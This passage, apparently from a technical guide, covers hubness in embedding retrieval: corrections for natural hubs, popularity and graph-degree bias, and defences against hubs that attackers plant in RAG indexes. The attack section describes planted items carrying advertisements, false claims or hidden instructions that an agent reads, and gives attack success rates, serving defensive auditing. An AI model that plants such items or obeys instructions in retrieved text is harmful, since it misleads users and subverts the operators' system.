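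The choice of k can also cause problems, because ten neighbours may be too many in a sparse region. *SATTC* (2026), which matches brain recordings to images, therefore adjusts the neighbourhood size to the local density. In some tasks, CSLS doesn't help. *ADELT* (2023) tried it when translating code between two machine learning frameworks, PyTorch and Keras. It made no significant difference in one direction and hurt the results in the other, so the final system left it out.

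### Normalising against past queries

A query bank is a stored sample of earlier queries that stands in for future ones. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, used such banks to search for videos with text. One of the formulas they tested is the inverted softmax:

score(q, d) = exp(β s(q, d)) / Σ exp(β s(b, d))

The sum runs over every query b in the bank, and β controls how much weight the closest queries get. Taking logarithms also turns this into a fixed penalty, b(d) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β s(b, d)). The engineer can calculate this penalty in advance and store one number per document.

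Without a correction, the right video came first for 14.9% of queries. With a bank of 5,000 queries from the same dataset, the inverted softmax raised this to 17.1% and CSLS raised it to 16.8%. When the bank held film descriptions instead, the inverted softmax reached only 11.6% and CSLS 13.4%, both worse than no correction. The film descriptions retrieved only a small subset of the videos, so they couldn't reveal most of the hubs. A bank from the same dataset failed in the same way when Bogolin and colleagues filled it with the queries that retrieved the fewest different videos. An engineer should therefore check how many different documents a bank retrieves before using it.

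Bogolin and colleagues also designed a safer version, the dynamic inverted softmax. It applies the correction only if the uncorrected top result was also the top result for some query in the bank. With the film descriptions it stayed at 14.9%, and with the matching bank it reached 17.0%, almost as high as the unrestricted correction.

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, made the method easier to run at scale. Their penalty is α times the document's average similarity to its k nearest queries in the bank. With α = 1/2 this gives the same ranking as CSLS, but they tuned α and k on examples with known answers. They store the penalty as an extra coordinate of the document's vector and add −1 to the query's vector, so that an ordinary inner-product search returns the corrected score:

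(q, −1) · (d, b(d)) = q · d − b(d)

On one image collection, the most frequently retrieved image was the top match for 162 captions before the correction and 48 after. The share of captions with the right image in first place rose by 7.1 percentage points with a bank from the same collection, but by 3.0 with a bank from another. Those gains are for CLIP, an older model that links images and text. Stronger models with extra training on the test domain gained less, and a few lost up to 0.7 points.

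### The Sinkhorn version

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* that the inverted softmax gives every item the same total weight across the queries. Their Sinkhorn normalisation also gives every query the same total weight. It starts with a table of exp(s/τ), with one row per query and one column per item, where τ plays the role of 1/β. It rescales the rows to equal sums, then the columns, and repeats until the row sums are nearly equal to each other and so are the column sums. Each item gets a column multiplier v(d), and the penalty is b(d) = −τ log v(d).

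One video search model ranked the right video first for 43.9% of queries without the method and 49.2% when the method could use the test queries. With training queries, which are closer to what a live system has, the figure was only 44.5%, slightly below the inverted softmax at 44.8%. Adding a bank of training videos, the "dual bank" of the title, raised it to 45.2%. On an image collection, the gain in this more realistic setting was much larger, from 58.8% to 67.1%. Pan and colleagues also found that the dual-bank version needs a large query bank, and that the simpler inverted softmax did better with a small one.

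The Sinkhorn version is also harder to maintain, because every new document can change all the other penalties, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation as the index grows. With the inverted softmax, the engineer only has to compute the new document's similarities to the bank.

### How far this evidence applies to text

Most of the retrieval evidence comes from searching images and video. In those benchmarks each item usually has its own few captions, so all items are the right answer about equally often. A method that evens out retrievals therefore moves the results towards the correct distribution. In a company's document index, however, one passage may answer a hundred questions and another may answer none, so forcing equal retrieval would be wrong. A text system will probably gain less than the image search results suggest.

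*Geometric Gain Graph* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare example from text RAG. Its system links documents in a graph and penalizes hubs by multiplying the weight of each link into document j by exp(−β ρⱼ), where ρⱼ is the document's average similarity to the whole collection. With one of two embedding models, the system scored 66.5 for answer quality, averaged over three sets of multi-step questions, compared with 64.5 for the best competing system. The systems differ in much more than the penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Li and colleagues set β to 0.7 for one question set and 0.1 for the other two, which suggests that engineers need to tune it for each index.

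### What a correction can break

A general document may be retrieved often because it answers many queries. Suppose a user asks what travel insurance usually covers, and the overview scores 0.74 while the altitude clause scores 0.66. With the same neighbourhood averages as before, CSLS gives the overview 0.80 and the clause 0.82, which ranks the wrong document first. The penalty depends on how often a document is close to queries, regardless of whether it answers them. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which uses a related score to find translated sentences, acknowledges a similar problem with sentences that have many paraphrases in the collection.

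Repeated questions in a query bank can have the same effect. If the bank holds ten copies of one question and k is 10, the document that answers it gets a neighbourhood average equal to its similarity to that question, say 0.85. Its CSLS score for the question is then also 0.85, and a worse document with a similarity of 0.70 and an average of 0.50 ranks above it with a score of 0.90. The engineer should remove near-duplicates from the bank, even if the audit counted repeats.

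A bank also goes out of date. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, found that degrading the query videos with noise and other distortions made hubs more dominant. To address this, they recalculate the correction from a rolling memory of recent queries. In a text system, a new product or a change in how an agent words its searches could also make an old bank unsuitable.

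Hubs may also help guide searches in a fast index. HNSW, a widely used index, links each vector to nearby ones and searches by following the links towards the query, with sparse upper layers for long jumps. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, removed these layers on 13 benchmark datasets and found almost no difference in speed or accuracy on high-dimensional data. They propose that hubs serve the same purpose as the layers, because searches pass through these well-connected points early on the way to more specific ones. The evidence is stronger for straight-line distance than for cosine distance, where visits were much less concentrated on a few points.

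This is a reason to leave the index unchanged at first. The search can fetch a longer list, such as 200 candidates instead of 20, subtract the penalties and reorder the list, but this can't add a document that isn't among the 200. Storing the penalty as an extra coordinate applies it to the whole index, but it also changes the distances HNSW uses to build its links, so an engineer who does this should recheck how many of the true best matches the index finds.

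### When to correct

A correction is worth trying when the top hubs keep passages that answer the question from reaching the reranker. If the altitude clause is already among the reranker's hundred candidates and the reranker puts it first, changing the earlier ranking gains nothing. It's also best to leave the ranking alone if the hubs are useful overviews, if skewness is close to the chance value, or if there are too few real queries to build a bank.

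Otherwise, the engineer should delete the junk first and then try the simplest correction that fits the cause. Centring suits hubs caused by the cone. For other hubs, a penalty based on a bank of recent queries is more promising, preferably with the safeguard that Bogolin and colleagues added. The Sinkhorn version is suitable only when the bank is large and well matched and the documents should be retrieved about equally often.

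The test should use queries whose relevant passages are known and that played no part in building the bank or choosing the settings. It should report broad and specific questions separately, because a gain on specific questions can hide a loss on broad ones. The correction should stay only if more of the relevant passages reach the language model. Lower skewness isn't enough to justify keeping it, since returning random documents would also lower skewness.

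## Detecting hubs planted by an attacker

The hubs discussed so far arise from the data and the embedding model. An attacker who can add items to an index can also plant a hub by writing an item that the search will return for many queries. The item can contain whatever the attacker chooses, such as an advertisement, a false claim or hidden instructions for the language model. In the trekking example, a planted page promoting one insurer could turn up for most insurance questions, and the agent would read it each time.

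### How far planted hubs reach

Zhang, Fnu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, planted single images in a collection of 5,000 and searched it with 25,000 text captions. A planted image came first for 21,136 captions, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102. The right image came first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% afterward, but it stayed in the top ten almost as often (79.8%, down from 81.0%) because a single hub takes only one slot in each list. A RAG system usually passes several passages to the language model, so one planted hub does most of its harm through its content rather than by displacing other passages.

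This attacker knew the embedding model and had 100 captions of the kind users would type, but didn't need to see the other images. An attacker who doesn't know the model can prepare the image using similar public models. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the planted image came first for 76% to 77% of captions with two target models, but for at most 0.2% with two others. Keeping the embedding model secret is weak protection if it belongs to a popular family.

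In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked text indexes by planting vectors equal to 1% of each index. In the paper's first version, with 100,000 passages per index, at least one planted vector reached the top ten for 99.85% of queries in one test, and planted vectors filled 93.7% of the top-ten slots. In the October 2026 version, which uses much larger indexes, planted vectors reached the top ten for at most 94.4% of queries. An attacker who could read the whole index filled 53% to 77% of the top-ten slots, depending on the question set. One who couldn't read it and worked from public search queries filled 39% to 93%.

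These attackers wrote vectors directly into the database and attached text to them afterwards. Uploading a document gives less access if the system computes the embeddings itself. One percent of the index is also a lot to plant, at 10,000 items in an index of a million. But no single item has to be as extreme as the planted image. In the 100,000-passage test, each of the 1,000 planted vectors appeared for about 0.9% of queries on average, more than 90 times the average for the index.

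The attack also made the answers worse. When Li and colleagues connected a question-answering system to an attacked index, the system's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on one question set and from 23.2 to 7.5 on another.

Evidence from commercial products is more limited. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini search. As described there, the demonstrations show that a single document can mislead an assistant, but not that the document was a hub.

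### Why corrections for natural hubs fall short

Penalizing items for being close to typical queries works well against a universal hub, which is retrieved for queries on any subject. Zhang and colleagues tested the query-bank correction from Bogolin and colleagues, recalculating it after planting each image. The correction cut the share of captions for which the universal hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. The hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, which matters in RAG because the language model reads the whole list.

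A targeted hub is retrieved mainly for queries on one topic. Few queries in the bank are about that topic, so the penalty stays small, and under Bogolin and colleagues' safeguard it may not apply. Hubs aimed at a cluster of related captions ranked first for all of those captions without the correction and for 95.3% with it.

Another weakness is that penalties can be out of date. If an engineer recalculates them once a week, a hub planted on Monday may have no penalty until the following week. Corrections that need less computation also suppress planted hubs less. With one such correction, from Chowdhury and colleagues, the universal hub still reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

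Li and colleagues partly succeeded with centring followed by rescaling, which cut planted hubs' share of top-ten slots to between 2% and 12%. Only 59% to 77% of the original top-ten results remained, and they count the missing results as lost accuracy. Some of that loss may be harmless, because a correction is supposed to change the ranking.

### Scanning the index

The scanner built by Habler and colleagues searches the index periodically for documents with suspicious counts. It assumes an attacker who can add or change documents, knows the embedding model and can sample typical queries. A scan works as follows:

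1. Assemble test queries. The experiments used 10,000 per scan, half of them randomly chosen stored items and half the centres of clusters of stored items. The tool can also include real user queries.
2. Retrieve the top 20 results for each query and count how often each item appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. Turn each count h into a score, (h − median) / MAD, apart from a constant factor. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the counts from their own median. Extreme hubs barely move these two medians, unlike the mean and standard deviation.
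4. Measure how widely each item's appearances spread across subjects. With the queries grouped into C clusters, and p_c the share of the appearances that fall in cluster c, the spread is −Σ p_c log p_c / log C. It is 0 if all the appearances are in one cluster and 1 if they are evenly spread.
5. Combine these scores with weaker signals, such as whether the item keeps appearing after slight random changes to the queries.
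6. Send the items with the highest combined scores to a reviewer. The alert budget is the share of the index that the reviewer looks at.

In two image collections of about 5,000 items each, the scanner found nine of the ten planted hubs (90%) when it flagged 0.2% of items, or 10 alerts per collection. When it flagged 0.4%, or 20 alerts, it found all ten, but half the alerts were false. In a similar-sized collection of financial texts, it found all five planted hubs with five alerts. With so few hubs, finding one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 10 or 20 percentage points.

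If the alert budget is a percentage of the documents in the index, the number of alerts grows with the index. For a million documents, a 0.2% budget produces 2,000 alerts and a 0.4% budget produces 4,000. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need 67 or 133 hours per scan. If the attacker had planted ten hubs, at least 1,990 of the 2,000 alerts would be false. Reviewing a fixed number of alerts, such as the top 100, is more practical, and those alerts would probably include any hubs as strong as the ones in the experiments.

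Habler and colleagues also scanned a million passages from MS MARCO without planting any hubs. They suggest investigating any score above 10, because 99.9% of these passages scored 5.0 or less, while the hubs in the small collections scored 13 to 17. But scores from indexes of such different sizes aren't comparable. If the large scan also used 10,000 queries, it had 200,000 slots, so at least 80% of the passages had a count of zero. That makes the median and the MAD zero, so the formula needs a substitute for the MAD. It's safer for auditors to add a few harmless test hubs to a copy of their own index and see how those hubs score.

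The choice of test queries also affects how well a scan works. Li and colleagues tried a similar scan that used stored passages as queries. On one question set, when the attacker had read the index, the scan cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten slots from 77% to 7%. When the attacker had worked from public search queries, the share fell only from 93% to 92%, because the planted vectors lay close to users' queries and away from the stored passages. Scans therefore need real queries too, which Habler and colleagues did not use in their experiments.

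### Checking documents before they enter

A weekly scan leaves a hub in place for up to a week. *When Global Gating Is Enough*, by Pathak and Sharma, tests a check that runs before a document enters the index. It uses a fixed sample of M queries, called sentinels:

1. For each sentinel query q_j, store τ_j, the similarity of its k-th best document. A new document has to beat this score to enter the sentinel's top-k list.
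2. Embed the new document d and calculate the share of sentinel lists it would enter:

   h(d) = (number of sentinels with q_j · d > τ_j) / M

3. If h(d) is above a threshold θ, hold the document for review. Otherwise admit it and update the stored scores.

Pathak and Sharma set θ so that the check would hold back 1% of a separate sample of 5,000 ordinary documents. With 5,571 sentinels and k = 10, this gave a threshold of 0.0007, or about four sentinel lists. Their index held 100,000 documents, so the average document was on 0.56 lists. The check added about 3% to the time it took to process a new document.

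At this threshold the check caught all 24 universal hubs and, at the attack setting chosen for the main test, all 40 topic-specific ones. The attackers knew how the defence worked, but their target queries didn't overlap with the sentinels. All these hubs were embeddings with no real text behind them. When hubs had to be made of text, the check caught an average of 91% over five runs and 79% in the worst run. The check did much worse with one of the five embedding models, catching only 58% of the topic-specific hubs.

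Checking new documents before showing them delays them slightly. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 6.3 seconds in a backlogged system, compared with 3 milliseconds when it showed documents immediately. Six seconds hardly matters for a company's policy documents. For a live news feed, Xu and colleagues propose showing documents immediately but hiding any whose check hasn't finished by a deadline. With a backlog, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7.

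### Natural hubs trigger the same alarm

The entry check flagged 1.2% of random documents and 1.1% of definitions and overviews, but 86.2% of natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma defined natural hubs as the 1% of documents with the highest k-occurrence, so flagged hubs would make up about 0.86% of an index. In a million ordinary documents, the check would flag about 12,000 for review, including about 8,600 natural hubs. Users' queries retrieve these hubs more often than any other documents, so leaving them in a review queue could do real harm.

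Pathak and Sharma conclude that hub statistics alone can't separate natural hubs from planted ones. In their data, though, natural hubs seem to overlap mostly with the weaker planted hubs. The median natural hub appeared in 0.11% of the sentinel lists, and only one in a hundred appeared in more than 0.29%. The planted topic-specific hubs in the main test appeared for 6.6% of all queries on average, so a reviewer can start with the highest scores.

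However, an attacker can plant hubs that reach fewer queries. One weaker set appeared for only 1.1% of all queries but still reached a quarter of the queries on its topic, and 7.5% of its hubs passed the check. The gap between natural and planted hubs can also be much smaller in other indexes. When Zhang and colleagues searched bird photos with other bird photos, the planted image in the closest case appeared only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

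A count shows how many queries retrieve a document, but not who added it or why. A reviewer has to read each flagged document and also check where it came from. The upload log is better evidence of origin than a source named in the text, which an attacker can invent.

Checking a document's origin doesn't reliably identify planted hubs either. *RAGShield* (2026) blocks documents without a valid digital signature, but an insider with valid credentials can pass that check. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a filter based on origin can't tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, which is often what users of building regulations most need. Xu and colleagues recommend that once a reviewer confirms a planted hub, operators also withdraw any related items the evidence implicates, such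 as everything from a compromised account or a suspect batch.

### Whether to scan topic by topic

Habler and colleagues recommend repeating the scan with queries from one topic at a time, because a hub aimed at one topic may have a modest count overall. Pathak and Sharma tested a different situation and found that checking each topic separately brought no reliable benefit.

Habler and colleagues put ten planted hubs aimed at one topic in a collection with 15 harmless universal hubs, and allowed ten alerts. The overall scan found none of the planted hubs because the harmless ones took all ten alerts. When the scan used only queries from the target topic, it found all ten planted hubs. Even in the overall scan, though, the planted hubs outscored a randomly chosen clean item 99.5% of the time. In a collection of 5,000, that puts about 25 clean items above the average planted hub, so a longer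 list of alerts would have caught many of the planted ones. The topic scan was also given the right topic. An auditor who didn't know it and allowed ten alerts for each of 100 topics would have 1,000 alerts to review.

The entry check flags every document above its threshold, so harmless hubs can't displace planted ones from a list. Pathak and Sharma compared overall and per-topic versions of the check on five embedding models and two collections of 100,000 documents. In the main tests, the per-topic version never caught more hubs than the overall version, and in repeated runs with text-based hubs it caught slightly fewer. They attribute this to embeddings crowding into a cone, where a document that moves closer to one topic also moves closer to the others. However, in a narrow collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, they found that a planted hub could evade both versions.

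The planted images from Zhang and colleagues show both patterns. Hubs aimed at a cluster of related captions also reached the top ten for 18.4% of unrelated captions, about 90 times the average for an image in that collection, so an overall count would be enough to detect them. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word reached the top ten for 62% of those captions but for at most 0.7% of the others, which is 3.5 times the average and well within the range of natural hubs.

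It makes sense to count over all queries first, then add scans of topics where a planted answer would be especially harmful, such as medical advice or payment details. If the sample has few queries on a topic, it needs more before either kind of count is reliable for that topic.

### Groups of documents and single questions

An attacker can also spread an attack over many documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that an entry check can stop broad hubs but not a coordinated group of documents that each pass the check on their own and together poison the results for a target query. Pathak and Sharma's design monitors for many documents arriving in the same region of the embedding space, with periodic scans as a backup, but they didn't test it against a coordinated attack.

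Scans also become less reliable when planted items make up a large part of the index, because those items shift the median that the scores depend on. Habler and colleagues found that a planted item outscored a clean one 100% of the time when planted items made up 2% of the collection or less. At 10%, the rate fell to 87% for medical abstracts and 76% for computer code. They argue that simpler measures, such as an alarm on the rate of new documents, would reveal an attack that large.

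A hub count won't find a document aimed at a single question, because such a document isn't a hub. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that medical retrieval systems were vulnerable to documents made for queries the attacker had chosen, and they proposed a separate detector for such documents.

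## Testing for bias toward well-known entities and highly connected graph nodes

An index with no harmful hubs can still work well for famous entities and badly for obscure ones. To test for this, the auditor compares retrieval accuracy on questions about entities of different popularity. If the system stores its documents as a graph, the auditor also has to check whether the search is biased toward nodes with many connections.

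### Sorting questions by popularity

1. Collect questions that each concern one named entity, and identify the passages that answer them.
2. Look up each entity's popularity, such as its Wikipedia page views or the number of links to its page.
3. Sort the questions into groups, from the most popular entities to the least.
4. For each group, calculate the share of questions for which an answering passage reaches the top k results.
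5. Run the same questions through BM25 as a control.

The control matters because questions about rare entities can be harder for any search method. An index may hold thousands of passages about Paris and one about a small village. BM25 matches words and has learned nothing about who is famous, so if its accuracy drops as much as the embedding model's, the cause is probably the questions or the documents. The number to report is the extra drop:

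extra drop = (embedding accuracy on common − on rare) − (BM25 accuracy on common − on rare)

For example, if embedding search falls from 80% to 40% and BM25 falls from 78% to 70%, the extra drop is 40 − 8 = 32 percentage points.

The index also has to contain the answers. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) searched 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, for the answers to 500 questions about rare entities. Every retrieval method scored 0%, but such a small sample leaves out most rare entities, so the result isn't evidence of popularity bias.

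A random sample of entities will include very few famous ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a test of what language models know, measures an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In its sample, 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements and only 5% had 50 or more, so the paper drew 200 entities from each of three popularity groups. With 200 questions per group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance.

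### EntityQuestions and AmbER

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a test built from 24 kinds of fact in Wikidata, with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The paper compared BM25 with DPR, an early dense retriever, meaning a search model that compares embeddings instead of words. On Natural Questions, which DPR was trained on, DPR put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 80.1% of questions, compared with 64.4% for BM25. On EntityQuestions, DPR's figure was 49.7% and BM25's was 72.0%.

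The researchers tested the effect of popularity by sorting the entities in questions about birthplaces, headquarters and creators into eight groups by number of Wikipedia links. Each group had about the same total number of links, so the top group held a few very famous entities and the bottom group many obscure ones. DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25's accuracy varied less.

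Rarity was only part of the cause. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on birthplace questions about other people, using facts that shared no words with the test facts. Its accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. DPR has one model for questions and another for passages, and most of the gain came from retraining the passage model. Before retraining, the embeddings of passages about birthplaces lay close together, which made it hard to tell one person's birthplace from another's. A dense retriever can therefore handle rare names if it has learned to separate passages of the relevant kind, so an auditor should vary the type of question as well as the entity. The extra training also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

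Matching words helps less when two entities have the same name. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) built AmbER sets, groups of Wikipedia entities that share a name. For example, Abe Lincoln is the name of both a president and a trombonist, and the question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" contains enough information to identify the trombonist. For each name, they compared the entity with the most page views in October 2019 with its less popular namesakes. The table gives the share of questions about people for which the right page ranked first.

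| Retriever | How it works | Most popular person | Less popular namesakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Matches words | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| DPR | Compares embeddings | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| BLINK | Links names to Wikipedia entries | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Bootleg | Links names to Wikipedia entries | 77.1% | 59.1% |

All four did worse on the less popular people, and TF-IDF, the keyword method, had the largest relative drop. Like BM25, it counts matching words and gives more weight to rare ones. A famous person's name appears on more pages, and often more times on each page, so word counts can also favour the famous namesake. BM25 is therefore not a neutral control for shared names, and the auditor should compare the namesakes directly.

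AmbER also comes closer than EntityQuestions to testing for a popularity shortcut. A low score on rare entities in EntityQuestions shows that the search failed to find them, but not that it returned something more popular instead. In an AmbER set, the auditor can check whether the president's page outranked the musician's.

### What current retrievers do

Dense retrievers still have trouble with the rarest entities. *RPDR* (2026) divided the EntityQuestions and PopQA question sets into three popularity groups. BM25 beat all the standard dense retrievers on the rarest entities, while dense retrievers did better on the other two groups. But after training on additional generated examples, the paper's own dense retriever beat BM25 by 11.9% in top-ten accuracy on rare entities. This result agrees with the retraining experiment on DPR and suggests that the weakness comes from the training data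 rather than from embeddings themselves.

The weakness matters because engineers often add retrieval to make up for what a language model doesn't know about obscure subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that retrieval alone can't do this, because the retriever has trouble with rare entities too. The paper proposes estimating in advance which entities the retriever is likely to miss and making them easier to find when building the index.

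A retriever can also find the right entity and still choose the wrong passage. Avigad and colleagues, whose passage pairs showed that search favours expected answers, also ran a harder test that put the expected answer in an irrelevant sentence. One question asked for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship. The first passage, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", addresses the question but gives an unexpected answer. The second, "Mukul Roy died in India", contains the expected answer but isn't about citizenship. A retriever that ranked passages by their relevance to the question would always put the first one higher.

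| Retriever | Irrelevant passage ranked higher | Same, for the half of cases with the strongest expectation |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 36.6% | 41.0% |
| E5-large | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 65.0% | 75.0% |

These percentages don't apply to search in general. Avigad and colleagues included only cases in which the model already favoured the expected answer, and all the passages were single sentences made from templates. Some of the "irrelevant" sentences were close in meaning to the relevant ones, such as "is located in" when the question asked what a city is the capital of. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the rate ranged from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 99% or more for a few other kinds of question. The better evidence is that all eight retrievers chose the irrelevant passage more often when they favoured its answer more strongly.

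Another objection is that Roy isn't a citizen of Bulgaria, so a retriever that ranks the passage about India higher may be using correct knowledge. Avigad and colleagues addressed this by testing retrievers on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. All the retrievers still tended to rank evidence higher when it supported answers they already associated with the question. This could hide valid but less familiar options from a user who wants a full list of treatments or suppliers.

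An auditor can build a similar test from the system's own subject matter. For the trekking question, the auditor could write one passage in which a small insurer covers treks up to 6,000 metres and another in which a famous insurer sponsors a mountain race. If swapping only the two names changes the ranking, the retriever is responding to the names.

### How a graph search reaches its results

In knowledge-graph RAG, a language model builds the graph by extracting facts from each passage. Each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as "Marie Curie, doctoral advisor, Gabriel Lippmann". Many systems also add a node for each passage and connect that node to the entities the passage mentions.

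The graph helps when the answer depends on facts from different passages. *Breaking the Static Graph* uses the question "Which university did Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attend?" The passage about the advisor's education may not mention Curie, so a similarity search can miss it. A graph search can go from Curie to her advisor, Lippmann, and then to the École Normale Supérieure.

Many graph systems rank nodes with a random walk, in which an imaginary walker repeatedly follows a randomly chosen edge. If the graph is connected and the edges have no direction, the walker's long-run share of visits to a node v is

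share(v) = degree(v) / 2m

where m is the number of edges. The 2 is there because every edge has two ends. In a graph with 100 edges, a node of degree 50 gets 50/200, or 25%, of the visits, and a node of degree 2 gets 1%. The user's question has no effect on these shares.

Personalised PageRank makes the walk depend on the question by adding restarts. At each step the walker follows an edge with probability d, and otherwise jumps back to one of the seed nodes, which are the nodes that match the question:

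p′ = (1 − d) s + d p T

Here p lists the probability of being at each node, p′ is the same list one step later, s is the distribution over the seeds, and T contains the probabilities of moving from each node to each other node. Once the probabilities stop changing, walks that have taken exactly n steps since the last restart account for a share (1 − d) dⁿ of the total. *Breaking the Static Graph* sets d to 0.5, so 87.5% of the probability comes from walks of at most two steps. With d = 0.85, a common setting for ranking web pages, that share is 39%.

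Restarts keep the walker close to the question, but they don't remove the advantage of well-connected nodes. Suppose a seed has four neighbours. One is "United States", which has 50 edges, and each of the other three connects only to the seed and "United States". After one step, the walker is equally likely to be at any of the four. If it takes a second step, it is at "United States" 37.5% of the time and at each of the other three neighbours 0.5% of the time.

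According to *GraphER* (2026), a hub can collect probability from its many neighbours in this way even when neither the hub nor its neighbours matched the question well. The paper instead proposes a smoothing method that averages the scores of neighbouring nodes and never lets a node's score fall below its initial value.

### Measuring drift toward hubs

*Breaking the Static Graph* measured this drift in HippoRAG 2, a system based on personalised PageRank, and in its own modified version, CatRAG. HippoRAG 2 fixes the weights of its edges when it builds the index. CatRAG adjusts the search for each question in three ways:

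1. It adds the entities named in the question as weak extra seeds.
2. A language model rates edges leaving up to five of the seeds. CatRAG multiplies the weight of an edge by 0 if the model rates it irrelevant and by 5 if it leads directly to the answer.
3. It multiplies by 3.5 the weight of edges from a seed to a passage that contains a fact already matched to the question.

The measurement covered the ten highest-ranked entities for each of 100 random questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four facts each. HippoRAG 2 gave 45.7% of the probability to "super hubs", the 1% of nodes with the highest total edge weight. CatRAG reduced this to 42.5%.

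The next table compares ordinary embedding search, HippoRAG 2 and CatRAG, in that order, on 1,000 questions or claims from each dataset. Each system passed five passages to the same language model. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA need two facts to answer, and claims in HoVer need three or four to check.

| Test set | Relevant passages found (%) | All the evidence found (%) | Answer score |
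|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 55.4 / 61.4 / 64.9 | 21.1 / 30.5 / 34.6 | 36.1 / 43.2 / 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 70.8 / 85.9 / 87.0 | 41.6 / 66.1 / 67.6 | 56.9 / 68.1 / 69.7 |
| HotpotQA | 81.3 / 87.1 / 89.5 | 64.9 / 75.5 / 80.4 | 64.6 / 69.4 / 71.4 |
| HoVer | 65.7 / 71.2 / 76.8 | 22.1 / 34.8 / 42.5 | 64.2 / 67.2 / 69.0 |

CatRAG did best on every measure. Its largest gain over HippoRAG 2 in finding all the evidence was on HoVer, where one missing link leaves the evidence incomplete. But HippoRAG 2 beat embedding search on every measure despite its drift toward hubs, so the drift isn't a reason to stop using graphs.

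*Breaking the Static Graph* attributes the gains to the smaller share of probability on hubs. But that share fell by only 3.2 percentage points, and CatRAG also steers the walker directly toward relevant facts, which could improve the results even if the hubs' share stayed the same. The hub share also doesn't measure how much probability was misplaced, because a well-connected entity is sometimes part of the answer.

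*When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it kept the graph and starting weights the same and changed only the ranking method. It used 830 queries from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, and counted a document as highly connected if its degree was in the top 10%. Highly connected documents made up 56.8% of the top ten results with Personalised PageRank and 33.6% with the paper's own method, which adjusts scores to offset the effect of connectivity. Random selection would give about 10%, but the right target may be higher because the documents that hold the answers may be better connected than average.

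The paper also added connections to distractors, which are documents that don't help answer the question, and measured how their ranks changed. This directly tests for a popularity shortcut because the connectivity changes while the text stays the same. The paper's adjusted method made it harder for distractors to rise through extra connections alone. An auditor can run the same test on a copy of the graph by adding connections to a few distractors and counting how often they overtake documents that contain the answer.

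### Penalising well-connected nodes

*LiteRAG* explores the graph without a random walk. It starts from nodes that match the question and gives each neighbour a score:

score = similarity to the question × 0.7ᵏ × P

Here k is the number of steps from the starting node and P is a penalty for high degree:

P = 1 / (1 + δ log(1 + degree) ω)

The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor ω is 1 when the step leads into a different topical region and smaller when it stays in the same one. With δ = 0.5 and ω = 1, P is about 0.34 for a node of degree 50 and 0.65 for a node of degree 2, so the hub needs almost twice the similarity to get the same score. LiteRAG uses a much milder setting, δ = 0.05, which gives values of 0.84 and 0.95.

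A mild penalty can still change which nodes the search explores when their scores are close to the minimum. Suppose the minimum score is 0.45, and two neighbours one step away both have a similarity of 0.70. Without the penalty, both score 0.49 and the search explores both. With the penalty, the search keeps the node of degree 2, which scores 0.46, but drops the node of degree 50, which scores 0.41. If the node of degree 50 were in the same topical region as the starting node, ω would be 0.2 and the search would keep it, with a score of 0.47.

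In a test on 32 multi-step questions, removing the hub penalty nearly doubled average token use, from 2,291 to 4,522. The quality score barely changed, from 0.798 to 0.789, and a difference that small doesn't mean much with 32 questions. So in this system, hubs mostly increased token use. LiteRAG still gives central nodes some credit in its final ranking of entities, where structural centrality has a weight of 20%.

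Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAGE-RAG*, base their penalty on the documents retrieved for one question instead of the whole collection. Their system retrieves a broad set of candidates and connects sentences that mention the same entity. For a connection through a single entity, the hub value is

hub = candidate sentences that mention the entity / candidate sentences that mention the most frequent entity

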